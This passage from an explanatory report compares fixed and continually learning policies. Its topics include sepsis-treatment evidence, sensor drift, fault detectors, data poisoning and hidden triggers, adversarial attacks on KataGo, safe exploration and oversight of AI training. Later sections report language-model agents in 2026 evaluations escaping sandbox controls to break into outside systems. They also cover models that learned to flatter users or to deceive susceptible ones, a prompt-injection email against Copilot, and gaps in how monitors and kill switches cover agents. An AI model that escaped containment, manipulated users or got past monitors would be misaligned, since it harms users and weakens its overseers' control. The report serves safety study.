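$RR$ is the relative risk, inverted if it is below 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates it, which gives $RR = 1/\sqrt{0.81} = 1.11$ and $E = 1.46$. A hidden factor could thus explain the whole result if it were associated with both death and treatment that agrees with the policy, by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. The upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives an $E$ of about 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly have associations of that size, since a team that treats the infection quickly may also be quick to give other treatments.

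The team also ran checks in which a real effect should disappear, such as whether agreement predicted death in odd or even hours, and found no significant association. That is mildly reassuring. But the link with mortality depended on the analysts' choices, including step length, which is irrelevant to a doctor deciding whether to start a drug. The link was no longer significant when the team lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

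Murray and colleagues also question the reward, which subtracts 20 for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Over a long stay, the rewards for many small reductions could outweigh the penalty for a death. The study compared the policy with simple rules that start vasopressin late, for example when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 as a fairer threshold. Without a comparison at that threshold, the policy's apparent advantage may come from starting vasopressin earlier, which a hospital could do without a learning system.

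Evidence from randomised trials is more modest. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports no detectable overall effect in the large VASST trial, where 28-day mortality was 35.4% with added vasopressin and 39.3% with norepinephrine alone. Patients with milder shock did seem to benefit, which fits the policy's tendency to start vasopressin early.

### Which live test would settle it

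A developer can use recorded data to reject a policy without risking anyone, if the policy does badly in a large effective sample with known action probabilities. Records can also show that a claim has too little evidence behind it, as the 25 matching patients did. If the recorded decisions were randomised and the new policy is close to the old one, the records can justify a limited release. But they can't show that a very different policy is safe, or separate a treatment's effect from doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing it, and shadow mode doesn't help with either problem.

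A randomised trial removes hidden confounding by assigning treatments by chance. One such trial, VASSPR, tests when to start vasopressin in septic shock. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that switch every month between two guidelines. One recommends vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min, and the other once it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists it as no longer recruiting, with primary completion in July 2026.

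VASSPR tests fixed thresholds. If the lower one did better, that would support starting earlier, but it wouldn't show that the learned policy picks the right patients. Testing the policy would take a three-group trial comparing usual care, a simple early threshold, and care guided by the policy's recommendations. Kalimouttou and colleagues agree that the policy needs randomised trials before bedside use. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that researchers plan to introduce the policy in real clinical settings, which would be a good opportunity to randomise.

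Such a trial would have to be large. VASSPR's planners expected 2,050 patients to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a two-point difference in mortality between two groups would take about 15,000 patients.

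## How fixed and learning systems withstand change and attack

A fixed policy keeps the behaviour engineers tested, including any faults they missed. If conditions change or somebody finds a weakness, the policy repeats the same mistake until its owner replaces it. A system that learns in use can correct itself, but its updates can also follow random noise or data supplied by an attacker. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about which danger is greater.

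### When conditions drift

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language-model agents, warns that a policy learned offline may behave unpredictably if conditions differ even slightly from its training data. "Even slightly" seems too pessimistic as a general rule. The simulated delivery drone described earlier coped with light winds and failed often only in much stronger ones. The balloon and server-room policies also still worked after the move to real equipment.

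Developers can prepare a fixed policy for change by training it for the worst case. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form of this aim, which in the notation used so far is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; V_r^{\pi}(P)$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of conditions that the designers consider possible, and $V_r^{\pi}(P)$ is the policy's expected return under conditions $P$. Suppose one cooling policy saves 12% of the energy when the pipes are clean and nothing when they are dirty, while another saves 9% when they are clean and 6% when they are dirty. The formula selects the second policy because its minimum saving is higher. Developers often vary the simulator's conditions at random, or train an opposing policy to choose the conditions that do the most damage. The opposing policy is harder to use because its ability must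 stay in balance with that of the policy it is training. Both methods protect only against conditions that the designers thought to include, and preparing for more conditions usually reduces performance somewhat on ordinary days.

The alternative is to retrain as conditions change, but frequent retraining can be worse than none. Suppose a temperature sensor drifts by 0.01°C a day, and each day's data give an estimate of the drift with a random error of 1°C (the standard deviation). A controller that averages the last $n$ days has a typical error of about

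$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{0.01\,n}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

The squared term comes from relying on old data, and $1/n$ comes from noise. If a fixed controller was exactly right at release, its error grows by 0.01°C each day.

| Days of data in each retraining | Typical error after retraining | How long a fixed controller does better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00°C | 100 days |
| 7 | 0.38°C | 38 days |
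| 27 | 0.24°C | 24 days |
| 90 | 0.46°C | 46 days |

With these numbers, 27 days is the best window. A controller that reacts to each day's data does worse than a fixed one for more than three months. After that it does much better, since a fixed controller would be off by 3.65°C after a year.

Sudden changes can reverse the result. Suppose the sensor is off by 1°C on day 100 and a technician recalibrates it. The fixed controller is immediately right again. The controller with the 27-day window has learned to correct for a drift that no longer exists, so it is wrong by about 0.87°C and will need weeks to recover unless somebody discards the old data. The real chiller plants had both kinds of change, but their trials didn't include a frozen controller for comparison, so they can't show which effect was larger.

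### Recognising unfamiliar situations

An owner could keep a policy fixed and intervene only when conditions become unfamiliar, if a detector could raise an alarm in time. Such detectors score how unusual each step looks and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Researchers have tested detectors on increasingly realistic faults. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) introduced faults at random times and measured both delay and false alarms. *DEEDEE* (2025), which proposes a newer detector, reports that these faults included wind, altered gravity and failing sensors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the leading detectors failed when disturbances were correlated over time. Many real faults have this property. For example, a sensor that reads high now will probably still read high a minute later.

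*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a fixed policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. The policy receives eight readings, such as position, speed and tilt, and chooses among four engine commands. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes, then introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through each test episode, with 20 episodes per fault. The score in the table is the chance that a detector rates a faulty step as more unusual than a normal step at the same point in the episode, so guessing would score 0.5. A delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

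| Fault | Score of the best detector | Its average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, missing or scrambled readings | 0.998–0.999 | 0–1 |
| Abrupt switch to a different regime | 0.997 | 0 |
| Engine command stuck | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements scaled up or down | 0.927 | 297 |
| The same scaling, introduced gradually | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 323 |
| Only the main engine's effect changes | 0.636 | 334 |

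Broken sensors were therefore easy to spot, while changes in how the spacecraft responded to commands were mostly hard to spot. The same detector was best on all four faults in the lower part of the table. It follows an approach Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which a group of neural networks predicts the next readings from the current ones and the chosen action. The score is the error of the closest prediction. The detector separated faulty steps from normal ones fairly well but raised alarms very late, because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal data.

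A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false ones. To catch 95% of faulty steps, this detector would have to flag about 38% of normal steps, averaged over the nine faults. At that rate, a chiller plant with five-minute steps would get over 100 false alarms a day. An operator could wait for several alarms in a row, but that would bring back some of the delay. For the scaled movements, a simpler detector based on recent trends took only 27 steps to raise an alarm and scored almost as well (0.899). Small changes were difficult to detect. At the mildest scaling tested, Haider's approach scored 0.61 and would flag 70% of normal steps.

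Results from one simulated spacecraft can't show which detector is best for a building or a hospital. The contrast between broken sensors and altered behaviour is more likely to apply to other systems, because a worn machine can produce readings that each look normal. This is a problem for fixed policies, which depend on somebody noticing the wear.

Detectors suit learning systems even less. Mittag and colleagues point out that a policy's actions affect what it observes next. When the policy changes, it will therefore reach new situations even if nothing is wrong, and a detector fitted to the old policy may raise false alarms. Refitting the detector after each update avoids this, but if a fault has already entered the recent data, the refitted detector will treat it as normal.

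### What an attacker can reach

Wear and drift are not trying to defeat the policy. An attacker is, and can look for the rare situation in which it fails.

| Route of attack | Fixed policy | Policy that learns in use |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Before release, with effects that last until replacement | Again whenever the system retrains on its logs |
| Rewards and feedback | Only during training | Throughout use |
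| Observations | Throughout use | Throughout use, and false readings can also enter the training data |
| Opponents | Can practise against a policy that stays the same | Face a changing policy, but may influence what it learns |

Tampered records do the most damage where genuine ones are scarce. In the earlier server-room example, running the fans normally was worth 10 and running them slowly was worth 2. Suppose 1,000 records include only 20 genuine trials of slow fans. If an attacker adds 17 false records that give slow fans a value of 20, the average for slow fans rises to 10.3, and a learner that compares averages will switch to running the fans slowly. The false records make up less than 2% of the data. With 500 genuine trials of slow fans, the attacker would need 401 false records.

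Some of the methods for learning from limited data would help. Conservative Q-learning applies a large penalty to actions that are rare in the records, so it would probably resist the 17 false records. A minimum count, as in SPIBB, would help less, because slow fans already have more than ten records. Counting independent sources, such as separate buildings, instead of records would help more. That requires provenance, a trustworthy account of where each record came from and who could have changed it.

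A hidden trigger is harder to catch. The attacker alters the training records so that the policy learns to behave badly only when a particular signal appears, such as an unusual combination of readings. If the signal never occurs in testing, the policy can pass any number of trials. The $3/n$ rule doesn't cover this risk, because the attacker chooses when the signal appears. Freezing the policy preserves the trigger. Checking the records' provenance is better protection, since it can keep the altered records out of training.

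If a system learns during use, an attacker can instead change its behavior by giving it false feedback. Suppose an exercise app pools reports from 80 users, and its prompts really add five minutes of walking per person. If one user falsely reports that prompts reduced their walking by 400 minutes, the average effect becomes slightly negative, and the app stops sending prompts to everybody. Limiting each user's influence on the average would prevent this. If the app caps each report at 30 minutes in either direction, one false report lowers the estimated benefit only from 5 minutes to about 4.6, and it takes 12 dishonest users out of 80 to reverse the decision.

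The cap shrinks honest reports from people who respond unusually strongly, and it offers little protection if one person can open 12 accounts. It also can't help when most users sincerely reward something harmful, a problem that has little to do with tampering.

False observations threaten both fixed and learning systems, and an attacker may not need access to the system's training or internal workings. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant based on language models. A specially written email could make Copilot expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Copilot is very different from a chiller controller, but both act on inputs that outsiders may be able to alter. Researchers reported the weakness publicly, and it has since been patched, which would have been impossible if the assistant couldn't change after release.

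### KataGo and its opponents

The most thorough study of attack and repair comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores what might follow. Search is measured in "visits" to possible positions, and KataGo is superhuman with as few as 64 visits per move. It improves by playing against itself and training the network to predict the stronger play that the search produces.

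In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the opponent won over 99% of games when KataGo played without search and over 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman.

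The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger and lost the whole ring. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, explained in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that rings are very rare when KataGo plays itself, so the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups and fail for rings. KataGo's current training run has produced more than 95 million games, according to its training site, but the network still learned too little about a shape that a human can understand from a few examples.

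### Three attempts to repair it

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, about 0.08% of its practice games started from such positions, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program could reliably beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the repaired versions and tested two defences of their own.

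One defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the team trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's games were against the attacker, a far larger share than in Wu's training. The other defence replaced the type of neural network, because the original design, which processes the board in small local patches, might have caused the weakness. The team trained a new Go program built on a vision transformer, which compares distant parts of the board more directly, and estimated that the program reached the level of top human players.

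| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
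| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held up against a newly trained attacker. In the "gift" attack, which was a new kind, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo made this mistake even though its network had an input that marked such illegal moves. The attacker needed only 6% of the computing used to train KataGo.

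In February 2024, Wu added examples of both the gift attack and the latest ring attack, but the team still found another ring attack that beat the May version. The transformer also failed, so the original network design wasn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the self-play training, which does little to make a program explore strategies it would never use itself.

The defences made attacks harder. In the arms race, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had trained against, given enough search. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended program. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that more search also helped the December 2023 version, whose losses to the ring attack fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536.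 Even so, a program that loses a quarter of its games to a weak player isn't robust, and a controller that has to act within a second may not have time for 16 times as much search.

Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Rings can vary in size, shape and surroundings in too many ways to list. KataGo has also released a transformer network. *Transformers are here*, from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, credits the network with stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but KataGo was already strong in ordinary play. The earlier transformer also lost to a ring attack, so the new network's robustness will remain uncertain until somebody trains a new attacker against it.

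Go was a favourable setting for the defenders because the rules are exact, an opponent has few ways to interfere, and the program is far stronger than any human. It also helped the attackers, because they could practise as long as they liked against a frozen copy of the program. Few outsiders could do this with a hospital's treatment policy or a private company's chiller controller.

### Choosing defences for each arrangement

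Owners of a fixed policy can make it harder for attackers to practice against it by keeping the network private and limiting how many queries outsiders can send. The Go results suggest that this helps only partly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits without ever having played it before, and humans used the same idea against several programs without access to their networks. Owners should assume that a weakness found in one system may exist in similar ones.

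Before releasing a policy, a developer can hire people to train an attacker against it, which tests far more than random trials do. The policy may still be unsafe if the attacker fails. In the arms race between attackers and successive versions of a policy, some attackers did poorly against the version they were trained to beat, but the final attacker beat every version. The researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training, and that the versions they faced were no stronger than the last version.

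Updates are valuable once an attack is known. Tseng and colleagues found that, in an arms race between attacks and repairs, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. This supports periodic retraining over a policy that never changes, as long as the developer tests each repair. It doesn't show that continuous learning would be safer. The researchers suggest a program that updates while attackers are still learning to exploit it, but they didn't test one. In a real service, such a program would also learn from games that attackers had chosen to play.

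Each update should preserve the defenses learned in earlier ones. KataGo stayed strong against previous attackers in the arms race because its training data still included games from all earlier rounds. A learning system that keeps only recent data could lose its defense against an attack it hasn't faced for a while, and the attack could then work again. Developers can guard against this by keeping known attacks in the training data and testing every new version against them before release.

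The main remedy for a bad update is to roll back to an earlier version, but the owner has to know which one to restore. If a system updates weekly and somebody notices tampering a month after it began, the last four or five versions are suspect. Records of what data went into each version, like those kept in the dental-care trial, would help the owner find the latest clean one. If a policy was trained on poisoned data from the start, there may be no clean version to restore.

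Restoring an old version also restores its weaknesses. If KataGo's developers undid a bad update by returning to a network from before December 2022, they would bring back a program that lost 97% of its games to the original attacker. Similarly, if a building controller had learned to compensate for a faulty sensor, rolling it back could remove that compensation. An owner who rolls back therefore needs to test the old version against current conditions and every attack discovered since its release, and to have a simpler controller ready in case the old version fails.

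## Whether learning can be kept within safe limits

Rolling back an update helps only after it has gone wrong. Supporters of learning during use think designers can also limit the damage in advance by restricting what the system may try. The dental-care app is an easy case, since the worst it could do at any moment was send an unwanted prompt or withhold a useful one. Critics reply that such limits work under ordinary conditions but fail when something unusual happens, which is when people need them. The same dispute arises before release if a developer trains a policy on live equipment or trains a language model that can use tools and might reach the internet.

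Experiments seem to disagree partly because some researchers count violations during training and others count only violations by the finished policy. A finished policy can stay within every limit even if it broke them thousands of times during training.

### Counting violations during learning

In 2019 three OpenAI researchers, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, with their paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. In their tests, they counted the steps on which the robot broke a safety rule and set a limit of 25 on average per 1,000-step episode.

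The researchers measured the finished policy's return and cost, as well as the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A learner that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would still have broken a rule on 250,000 steps. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but few owners would accept them from a real machine.

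Ordinary algorithms collected the most reward but did little to avoid the hazards. Algorithms with the adjustable penalty described earlier ended up close to the limit but collected much less reward. Constrained policy optimisation went over the limit on nearly every task, even though in theory each of its updates stays at or near the limit. This happened because the software only approximates the calculation that the proof assumes.

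Ray and colleagues averaged three training runs per task, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). This average can hide large differences between runs. For example, runs with costs of 75, 0 and 0 per episode have an average cost of 25. Even if all three runs stayed within the limit, up to 63% of future runs could plausibly exceed it ($1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$).

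Some violations come from the way the penalty adjusts. In the earlier example, a plant ran at three times its limit for seven days before the penalty grew large enough to change its behaviour. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses a method from control engineering to make the penalty respond to the current excess as well as the accumulated one. If the plant's penalty also included the latest day's excess, the plant would run at that level on four of the first seven days instead of all seven. It would still exceed the limit on the first day, because the penalty adjusts only after a violation has occurred.

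Methods that prevent more violations generally need more knowledge before learning begins. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) first estimates which situations are dangerous, using records of violations that had to be caused beforehand. It then hands control to a separate recovery policy whenever the main policy proposes an action that is too risky. Its ratio of successes to violations during training was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation, and three times better on a physical robot.

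*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) learns a model of the system and estimates the model's errors. It explores where the model is uncertain, but only with plans that look safe even if the model is wrong by as much as the estimate allows. The proof that it stays safe during learning assumes a safe starting policy and accurate error estimates. The version for camera images only approximates the theory, as constrained policy optimisation did with its own theory, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, although it did well on benchmarks.

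| Approach | What designers need beforehand | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable penalty | A cost signal | Many |
| Recovery policy | Records of past violations | Fewer |
| Cautious model-based exploration | A safe starting policy and reliable error estimates | None with high probability, if the assumptions hold |
| Verified safety layer | A model that covers everything the system might do | None in simulated tests |

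The last row comes from *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), which compared several kinds of safety layer on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. None of the layers allowed a safety violation, and the trained policies performed about as well as unprotected ones. So exploration can stay within limits if engineers understand the system well enough to model it. This is somewhat encouraging for chiller plants, but people often turn to RL because they can't write down such a model.

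A person, rather than a model, can sometimes keep learning within safe limits. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jianlan Luo and colleagues trained real robot arms on tasks such as assembling parts while an operator stood ready to take over. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours to learn, and the operator intervened less as the policies improved. This shows that learning on real equipment is practical where a person can anticipate a problem and react in time. Human supervision would not work for faults that develop in milliseconds or for thousands of agents running at once.

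### The drop when an offline policy starts learning

One way to avoid dangerous early mistakes is to train a policy on recorded data before it learns online. But performance often falls sharply early in online learning, and the policy sometimes loses much of the benefit of its offline training before it recovers.

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the problem to the caution that makes offline learning work. Suppose running a server room's fans at normal speed is worth 10 and running them at medium speed is worth 6, but conservative training has pushed the estimates down to 4 and 2. The ranking is still right, so the policy chooses normal speed. Once online, it tries medium speed and learns that it is worth 6. Because this is higher than the estimate of 4 for normal speed, the policy switches to the worse setting until it happens to try normal speed again.

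Cal-QL stops conservative training from pushing estimates below the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the records. If the old policy earned 9, both estimates would stay at about 9 or above. A trial of medium speed would then lower that speed's estimate towards 6, and the policy would keep using normal speed. The method needs a one-line change to conservative Q-learning, and it beat earlier methods on 9 of 11 simulated tasks.

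Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, found a related cause. The system's new experience differs from the recorded data, so the value estimates can suddenly become badly wrong when training first combines the two. Running the unchanged policy briefly and adding its results to the data before any updates largely prevented this.

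Operators can follow that advice easily, but both papers measure return rather than safety violations. A policy that passed its release tests can also get worse within hours of starting to learn, so tests on the frozen policy don't cover the period when supervision matters most.

### Language models that learn from users

Chatbot developers have a different problem, because people may reward the behaviour that a limit should prevent. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and it sometimes encouraged anger or impulsive decisions.

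According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, as did a trial of the new version with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the new version anyway. The trial was a poor safeguard because, like the reward, it would favour a model that flattered users if users liked flattery.

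OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. It changed the model's instructions late on the 27th, began a rollback on the 28th and finished it about a day later. The model did not learn continuously, so the company had a fixed earlier version to restore. But around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many people to the new version. Restoring the old model couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

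An earlier experiment showed that the harm can be much less visible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy conversations and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings, for example by encouraging harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement.

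In one set of tests, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to see only two susceptible users, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. The manipulation would also have little effect on the overall average.

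Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but in others produced subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The experiment shows that a limit on average harm protects a small group poorly, even when nobody has tampered with the feedback. It can't show how common such manipulation is in real products, because the users were simulated and the models were small by current standards.

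Some companies now train on live use more often than OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Cursor's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor releases a version, collects users' responses for the next training step, and repeats the process, which took between one and a half and two hours at the time. In the company's worked example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and staying silent earns nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion has an expected reward of

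$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor reports that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These are the company's own figures, and acceptance is only a proxy for correct code.

The main safeguard is that a suggestion has no effect until the programmer accepts it. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can act more freely, so the faults it learned from live feedback were harder to ignore. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, but the GPT-4o case shows that such tests catch only the faults someone has thought to measure.

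### When agents reached outside systems

The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved language-model agents that could run code and use software tools. Most happened during evaluation, when a developer measures what a model can do without updating it, and one happened during training.

| Incident | Stage | What happened | Pause that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Evaluation | Agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and outside systems | Two weeks for RL training of models meant for release, longer for the largest planned run |
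| Anthropic, two incidents reported in late July | Evaluation | Models took unauthorised actions on real systems | Several weeks for training of unreleased models |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training | A model reached an outside chatbot | 11 days for training and evaluation of the most capable models |

The July evaluation tested the models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also reached other outside services, including one used by a customer of the computing company Modal Labs.

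According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations. The case therefore provides little evidence of whether the monitors work, though it shows a good deal about what happens when developers treat evaluation as safer than training.

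Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Redwood described the agents as seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. In one of Anthropic's incidents, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 continued to treat its environment as a simulation after encountering evidence of the live internet.

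Both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as part of the cause. A model that has earned reward in training by cheating on a task may keep looking for shortcuts when a real system is within reach. The limits on what training *rewards* therefore matter as well as the limits on what the model can *touch*. (Not every delay in 2026 was a response to these incidents. Anthropic also put off pretraining of new models for six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any security incident, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.)

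OpenAI's August rules required staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The requirement covered RL training with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, the monitor caught a training incident quickly, and a person looked at the alert almost at once. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

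Both sides can cite this incident. The new monitoring worked on a live training run, which is better evidence than any simulation, but the stopping rule failed in the first publicly known case where it mattered.

### Cutting off the internet, and stopping a run

Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. On 18 November OpenAI said it believes that frontier training in general should have no live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It also concluded from the July incident that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

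In this report's terms, this moves the training from the real setting to a simulator. The models still learn online, but in what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, so the containment had gaps even though it looked sound to its designers. Finding such gaps this way is much better than finding them during training.

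The change also postpones some of the risk. Once employees start using a model, it may get access to the internet, internal messages and code, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in its summary of the November post. The model then interacts with real systems for the first time and is subject to the same distribution shift as any policy trained in a simulator. OpenAI plans to rely more on alignment and system-level controls at that stage.

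The company built a system called Control Room to stop runs, and announced it in November. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model must check with Control Room that the job may continue before producing more output. Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. Raj (2026) calls this "fail-closed" in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

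All the times below are OpenAI's own figures:

| Interval | Time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July escape to alert, with the new monitors | About 30 minutes | Replay of recorded activity |
| September breach to alert | Within 15 minutes | Live incident |
| September alert to start of human review | 3 minutes | Live incident |
| September review to manual shutdown | About 2.5 hours | Live incident |
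| Stop instruction to no further output, with Control Room | At most 35 seconds | Company's description of the system |

Control Room replaces a slow, manual last step with a fast one, but somebody or something still has to decide to use it. If the September incident happened again and staff took the full 30 minutes to assess the alert, the run would stop about 46 minutes after the breach. Whether that is quick enough depends on how soon the harm occurs. In the July replay, Business Today reports, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, so 46 minutes would have been ample. In September the model reached an outside service before the alert, so no stopping system could have prevented it. That is a good reason to remove the connection altogether.

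Monitoring also has gaps. For frontier RL runs, a reviewing model checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which suggests that some turns last longer than that. For most other activity, the reviewer sees only what a cheaper detector flags, plus a random 5% of the rest. If the detector always misses some kind of misbehaviour, there would have to be 59 separate cases for a 95% chance that the reviewer sees at least one.

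Anthropic describes a different design, in which a monitor blocks an action that looks like an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. This is closer to the safety layers discussed earlier because it can act before the harm. However, it works only if the monitor recognises the attempt, and the only evidence so far is the company's own description. Independent evidence is also lacking for OpenAI's system, Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent tests of it, and no figures for how often staff have used it or how many stops were false alarms. The same article notes that a stopped job's other processes may keep running without the model. Code that the model had already started might presumably keep running too.

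### How far the lessons carry, and how to test the limits

Some lessons from small control systems apply directly to language-model agents. Penalties in training aren't enough on their own to keep a system within safe limits, and the system shouldn't be able to change the mechanism for stopping it.

The strongest guarantees don't carry over to agents that use computers, because nobody can model what such an agent might do as exactly as engineers can model a car's brakes. A chiller controller has no way to inspect the software that enforces its limits, but a computer-using agent can act on that software, as the July agents did when they attacked their own containment.

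Repeated trials are also harder for frontier models, because a developer can't train one hundreds of times. The owner of a building controller could run the whole learning process 300 times in a simulator with different seeds, add faulty sensors and hot weather, and count the runs that break a limit. If none did, the owner could be 95% confident that the breach rate is below about 1% in conditions like the simulated ones.

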